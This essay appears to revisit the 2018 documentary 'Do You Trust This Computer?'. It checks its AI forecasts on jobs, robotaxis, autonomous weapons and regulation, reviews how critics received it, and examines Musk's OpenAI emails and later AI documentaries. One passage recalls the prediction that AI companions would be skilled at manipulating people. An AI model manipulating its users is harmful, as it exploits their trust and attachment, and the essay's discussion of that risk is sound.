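Musk forecasts in the film that "We have five years", but he doesn't say what will happen when they are up. He then says superintelligence will arrive in his lifetime, which suggests he wasn't predicting it for 2023. Johanson took the five years as the time left before computers overtake us. Musk might also have meant the time left to make AI safe, or to regulate it.

If Musk meant that superintelligence would arrive within five years, he was wrong. ChatGPT appeared within that period, in November 2022, and made far more people take AI seriously, but it was nowhere near superintelligent. If he meant that we had five years to act, nobody can say yet whether he was right. The forecast is too vague to credit him with predicting ChatGPT or to count heavily against him.

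His other forecast is clearer but has not yet been settled. In December 2026 AI can write complex software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but superintelligence has not arrived. Musk is 55, so there is plenty of time left. Fortune (2025) reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had a median forecast of 2028 for human-level AI, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after then. Some forecasters now expect AI to outperform the best human experts within a year or two, while others put this closer to the middle of the century. The definition of human-level AI is also disputed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, considers the idea too loose to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically".

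Ferrucci also expected that "in three to five years", or roughly 2021 to 2023, a computer would learn by itself how to understand, much as the human mind does. In that period, language models became able to explain a joke, summarize an argument or answer questions about a story they had never seen. His timing was good if understanding means being able to do such things. The forecast is much harder to assess if it means having something like a human mind, and many researchers would say that has not happened.

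Ferrucci seems to have been wrong about which method would advance language AI. In the film he complains that most language AI relies on how words appear alongside other words instead of building logical models of the world. ChatGPT came from training a very large neural network to predict the next word, which is much closer to the approach he criticized.

Nolan predicted that people would want to "design our companions" and that AI would be "fantastic at manipulating us", and he deserves more credit for this than he usually gets. Millions of people now talk to companion chatbots, and some have become deeply attached to them. He expected these companions to have human faces, and Ishiguro expected people to befriend androids like Erica, but people talk to most of them by text or voice on a phone.

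### Radiologists, drivers and Baxter

Ng made a cautious forecast about jobs, saying that a 40-year career "in radiology just reading images" could be a challenge for new graduates. Radiology was still a good job in 2025, when American hospitals were struggling to find enough radiologists and training programs offered a record number of places. AI can read many kinds of scan, but radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Ng was talking about people who only read images, over a period that ends in the late 2050s, so it is too early to call him wrong.

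Barrat made much bolder forecasts, saying that America's four million professional drivers would be "unemployed soon" and that seven million people doing data entry would be jobless too. The second figure must include many people with other duties, since official statistics showed only about 200,000 data-entry keyers at the time.

Driverless taxis have arrived, and their use is growing quickly. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, increased its paid rides from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh, in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Waymo (2026) announced plans for more than 20 additional cities, including London and Tokyo. Its rivals have moved more slowly. Tesla's robotaxis were still operating only in Austin, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

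Even so, Sacra, which researches private companies, counted only about 4,000 Waymo vehicles in 14 cities in early November 2026. If each did the work of three full-time drivers, they would replace 12,000 people, or 0.3% of Barrat's four million. Most professional drivers work in trucks, vans and buses anyway, and the United States still has more than two million heavy-truck drivers.

Waymo's growth could make this comparison outdated fairly soon. The company was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In November it still said only that it provided "over half a million", but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that Waymo's weekly driverless mileage had risen by about half since the spring. Barrat's prediction about taxi drivers may still turn out to be right, though he was wrong to say "soon".

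Barrat's other example has aged worst of all. He says that Baxter, a two-armed factory robot, can do "almost anything we can do with our hands" and will replace three minimum-wage workers. Baxter was slow and rather clumsy, and its manufacturer, Rethink Robotics, closed in October 2018, less than two months after the film reached cinemas.

### Autonomous weapons

Russell's warning about autonomous weapons has held up better. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones and autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The Kargu-2 could attack without a data link to an operator, but the panel did not establish whether it had done so. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can follow a target by themselves if jamming cuts the connection with the pilot. A person has usually chosen the target by then, so these drones are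 not quite autonomous weapons.

The film includes a news clip with the correct prediction that such weapons were "years, not decades" away. Russell went further, calling them "weapons of mass destruction" and warning that one person could use them to carry out a massacre. Nobody has yet done so. Drones have killed a great many people in Ukraine, but human pilots steered most of them.

Gourley was right to expect an arms race, but he overstated how far American policy limits autonomous weapons. He says the defense secretary had made it "very, very clear" that the United States would not create fully autonomous attacking vehicles. Pentagon rules dating from 2012 require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and require senior officials to review some weapons, but they do not ban autonomous weapons.

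In August 2018 Paine was encouraged by the protests at Google. Metz reported that more than 4,000 employees had signed a petition against a $9 million AI contract with the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and soon promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The talks work by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement that most want. No binding treaty is in force, though António Guterres, the secretary-general, asked for one by the end of 2026, and the General Assembly has voted by large majorities for more work on the subject.

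### "Almost no regulations"

The film closes with a card describing AI as a "multi-billion dollar industry, with almost no regulations". In 2018 this was fair if it meant laws written specifically for AI. It was less so in Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation, a strict privacy law, took effect on 25 May, between the free weekend and the cinema release. Among other things, it limits decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. Earlier in the film, Kaplan says there is "no legal requirement" for how companies use personal data. That was too sweeping even for the United States, which had privacy rules for areas such as medicine and credit, though no general federal privacy law.

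The card is now out of date. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways, took effect in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August, and companies whose models could pose the most serious risks must assess and reduce those risks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring.

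In the United States, the states have passed most of the new AI laws. California passed an act in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one. Congress has dealt with narrower problems, including sexual deepfakes, but none of the major bills to regulate the most advanced AI had become law by early December 2026. An American viewer could still reasonably complain that federal regulation is thin, especially now that Waymo, a robotaxi company, has raised $16 billion in one investment round.

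The European act also exempts AI used only for military purposes, so the most ambitious AI law so far does not cover autonomous weapons.

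## How was the film received, and what did critics find missing?

Most critics thought the film was a good introduction for people who knew little about AI, but thin for everyone else. The Los Angeles Times called it lively but "breezy to a fault", with articulate interviewees who had no time to go beyond the basics. The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, “Do You Trust This Computer?”* criticized it for going no deeper than the Sunday papers. On Rotten Tomatoes, Ken Jaworowski of the New York Times calls it "a sleek and engaging watch". John DeFore of The Hollywood Reporter thought it was more thoughtful than some earlier films on the subject, but had trouble fitting in so much material.

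In May 2026 the film had a Rotten Tomatoes score of 69%, with nine favorable reviews out of 13. The score doesn't measure how much those nine critics liked it. A 2018 podcast page from Film School Radio lists the score as 75%, which would match nine favorable reviews out of 12, so one more unfavorable review may account for the difference.

Smaller outlets were similarly divided. Film Threat gave the film eight out of ten and found everyone in it credible. The blog J.B. Spins found it shallow and stitched together, but expected it to strike newcomers like a "revelation of Biblical proportions". Because everyone in the film sounds credible and newcomers are the least likely to notice its errors and unsupported claims, it needed to be more accurate.

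CleanTechnica's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL*, a mostly admiring review, points out that the interviewees never agree on what AI is. The film treats the 2010 flash crash as an example of AI, but the trading programs may have been following simple rules to sell at the first sign of trouble. The reviewer suggests calling this "Artificial Stupidity" instead. The film has no narrator to settle such questions.

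Nonfics recommended seeing the film quickly because it would be out of date within months. The material on the Baxter robot did become dated, but the discussion of superintelligence is more topical now than when the film came out.

Several critics found that the film didn't suggest what people should do. Anderson wrote in *Parents' Guide to Do You Trust This Computer?* that it "has scares, not solutions". Roger's Movie Nation gave it three stars in *Documentary Review* but found that it lacked the "action" step that usually ends a persuasive speech. J.B. Spins noted that the film criticizes the lack of regulation without suggesting any. MaryAnn Johanson wrote that Paine had left out existing ideas about lost jobs and emotionally responsive robots. She also noted the absence of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who thought Musk was wrong, though she added that Schmidt could be expected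 to say so.

### Vice's complaint

The most serious criticism came from Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing*. Paine interviewed people who ran AI companies, and they described a frightening future as though nobody could change it. Vice thought these people were in the best position to do something about it, but Paine never asked them why it had to happen or what their own businesses were doing to prevent it.

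The film shows Rana el Kaliouby at an elementary school, where first graders smile and frown into a camera to learn how Affectiva's software reads faces. According to Vice, Affectiva was developing the software to target consumers more effectively and sell them more Coca-Cola. The film never mentions this purpose.

The second is Sean Gourley, who talks about AI displacing millions of workers. Paine doesn't ask him about Primer, the AI company where he was chief executive, whose first customers included Walmart and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for the CIA. Nor does Paine ask about Gourley's earlier work on algorithms for predicting insurgent activity in Iraq.

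Vice is wrong to describe all the interviewees as people pursuing AI, since Barrat and Urban are writers and Markoff is a journalist. But its criticism is fair for the interviewees who are pursuing it. A chief executive who predicts mass unemployment should have to say whether his own product will contribute to it. The omission is also surprising because Paine directed *Who Killed the Electric Car?*, a film about what a company had done and why.

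Vice also argues that there is nothing "natural" about Kaplan's psychopathic machines, because developers who want maximum profit will train AI to be ruthless. This reasonably explains Facebook's news feed, but not Russell's cancer example, where the goal is generous. Better motives would help with some of the dangers in the film but do little to prevent loss of control.

### Paine's answers

Paine told The Pitt News that his interviewees had "a lot of vested interest" in the technology being beneficial, citing Musk, who used AI in his cars and rockets, and el Kaliouby. He thought this made their worries more striking.

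This point has some merit, because people who sell a technology usually have reason to play down its dangers, so their doubts count for more. It applies to el Kaliouby but much less to Musk, whose most specific warning was about a competitor.

After the Napa Valley festival, Paine told critics who wanted solutions that filmmakers did not have all the answers and that he trusted audiences to do some of the work. In the same interview, he did call for a ban on autonomous weapons, which he thought worth attempting even if it failed, because the attempt would show people how dangerous the weapons were. He also wanted wider access to AI, regulation of data and of efforts to build human-level AI, more women in the field, and public education about the AI hidden in everyday products.

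The film touches on some of these ideas but never brings them together. It could have ended with them instead of with Musk's advice to merge with AI. They also need more discussion than Paine gave them, because wider access could make regulation harder, since regulators can watch five companies much more easily than five thousand.

Paine's call for more women partly addresses The Village Voice's complaint that the film said little about Silicon Valley's lack of diversity. The reviewer also objected that American capitalism often puts the preferences of "tech titans like Musk" ahead of ethics. Paine was worried about powerful people too, and told The Pitt News that we could not leave AI to "five guys at Google, two guys at Facebook, the NSA and China", a list that omits Tesla and OpenAI.

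### Musk and OpenAI

Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as an alternative to Google's AI. He later sued OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online collection, shows that he was as worried about DeepMind in private as he was in the film.

Musk's fear of AI predated the film. In February 2016 he thought the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. A few days later, he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April, he wrote that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI.

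It is less clear what Musk meant by "democratized AI". In January 2016 someone warned him by email that publishing AI research openly could make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, replied that the company should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit. Musk answered, "Yup." He may have meant that everyone should use AI while only a few people knew how to build it.

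In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing and that a nonprofit could not raise that much. OpenAI (2024) published emails from the negotiations that followed. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he expected this to "change quickly" as the board grew.

On 20 September, Sutskever and his fellow co-founder Greg Brockman objected. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities), but the negotiations had shown them that "absolute control" was extremely important to him. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could use DeepMind to create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they did not want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied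 nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough."

This is very close to the film's passage about an "immortal dictator", except that Musk's colleagues were applying the argument to him.

By 31 January 2018, Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He resigned the next month, about six weeks before the film's premiere, and told the staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. By the time viewers heard him call DeepMind's system a possible "Trojan Horse", he had spent two years trying to beat DeepMind and had not given up.

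OpenAI selected these emails while Musk was suing it, and its commentary is hostile to him. But ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also reported the "absolute control" email from the court case. The email doesn't single Musk out, since it also includes a question to Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, about whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

Musk says Altman turned a charity into a moneymaking business after Musk had put in $38 million. The trial did not settle whether that is true. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

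Vice suspected that many of the interviewees mainly wanted money. According to OpenAI, Musk said he did not care about the shares for himself and just needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Control seems to have mattered more to him than money, but the film's critics paid it much less attention.

### Neuralink and xAI

Musk was also co-founder and chief executive of Neuralink, which develops implants that connect the brain to a computer. When he recommends merging with AI in the film, he is describing a need his company hoped to meet.

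Shivon Zilis, who explains in the film why people need a faster connection, had a similar interest. She testified that from 2017 she worked on Musk's "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI" (Lopatto, 2026). The film's publicity lists her only as an OpenAI director. According to California Insider, she did not join OpenAI's board until 2020, so "director" may have been a job title.

None of this refutes what they say about merging. Musk may well have founded Neuralink because he already believed it, and Bostrom's doubts about brain implants would be just as strong if Musk had no stake in the technology. Viewers can judge an argument like this by thinking it through, but they have to decide whether to take Musk's word for his claim about Google's servers, and his rivalry with Google makes him a less reliable source.

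Paine could not have told viewers about the private emails, which came out years later, but Musk's roles at OpenAI and Neuralink were public. Listing his companies under his name would not have been enough. When Musk criticized DeepMind, viewers needed to hear that he had helped found a competitor. They also needed to hear that he and Zilis both worked for a company developing a closer connection with AI when the two recommended one. Musk's payment for the free weekend was public too, and there is no sign that it gave him any control over the film.

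Musk warned that a small group could take over the world with AI. In March 2023 he started another AI company, xAI, which became one of the major AI laboratories under him. Paine could hardly have predicted this, but it changes how the film looks now.

### Its effect on viewers

Nobody seems to have measured whether the film changed people's minds. The reviews came mostly from film critics and technology writers. AI researchers who were not in the film appear to have said little about it publicly. Pepperdine University includes it in a library guide to AI, a small sign that teachers still find it useful.

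The film averages 7.3 out of 10 on IMDb from about 1,700 ratings, and some viewers reacted strongly. One IMDb user who found it through Musk's Twitter account was "afraid for the future of the human race now". Another viewer, writing on Rotten Tomatoes just after the free weekend, called for immediate regulation. But people who watch a film because Musk recommends it may already share his worries. To measure the film's own effect, someone would have had to question the same viewers before and after they watched it.

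### Two documentaries from 2026

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* questions the people in charge, as Vice had wanted Paine to do. Its director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father and looking for reasons to be hopeful. He interviewed Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, but Fortune (2026) reports that he tried and failed to talk to Musk. Hassabis, whose company Musk criticizes in Paine's film, speaks for himself in Roher's. Roher also interviewed critics of the industry, including the journalist Karen Hao and the researcher Emily Bender, according to Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*.

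Briefly's *A New AI Documentary Puts CEOs in the Hot Seat*, a summary of a Wired review, says that the executives' answers in interviews often lacked depth. When Roher asked Altman why anyone should trust him, Altman said, "You shouldn't." This answer is disarming, but it doesn't explain what OpenAI would do differently.

TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* complained that Roher left audiences to work everything out for themselves, which Paine had said he trusted them to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI risk closely, was much more impressed. In *Movie Review*, he called Roher's film brilliant and thought Roher had asked good questions but had been partly fooled by some of the optimists.

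Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* is more interested in who has power over AI and where their ideas came from. The project began when a company invited her to test a tool that would supposedly "democratize filmmaking". When she asked about problems she found with it, the company told her not to, as she recalls in Sundance Institute's *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*. She paid for the film herself and interviewed more than 40 experts, many over Zoom. Goldsmiths' *AI’s deep political project revealed in new documentary* describes the film's main argument, that AI traces back to eugenics, the movement to "improve" the human population by ranking and segregating people.

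The film *Ghost in the Machine* deals directly with the questions about power that The Village Voice thought Paine had neglected. TheWrap's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ Review* (2026) admired its attack on AI hype and Musk, but InSession Film's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ is Already Behind the Times* (2026) found it already out of date when it came out.

The Sundance article is weaker on the danger that most worried Musk. It says the film's promises of general AI are just sales pitches to investors. Some surely are, but a company can exaggerate to its investors while building something dangerous.
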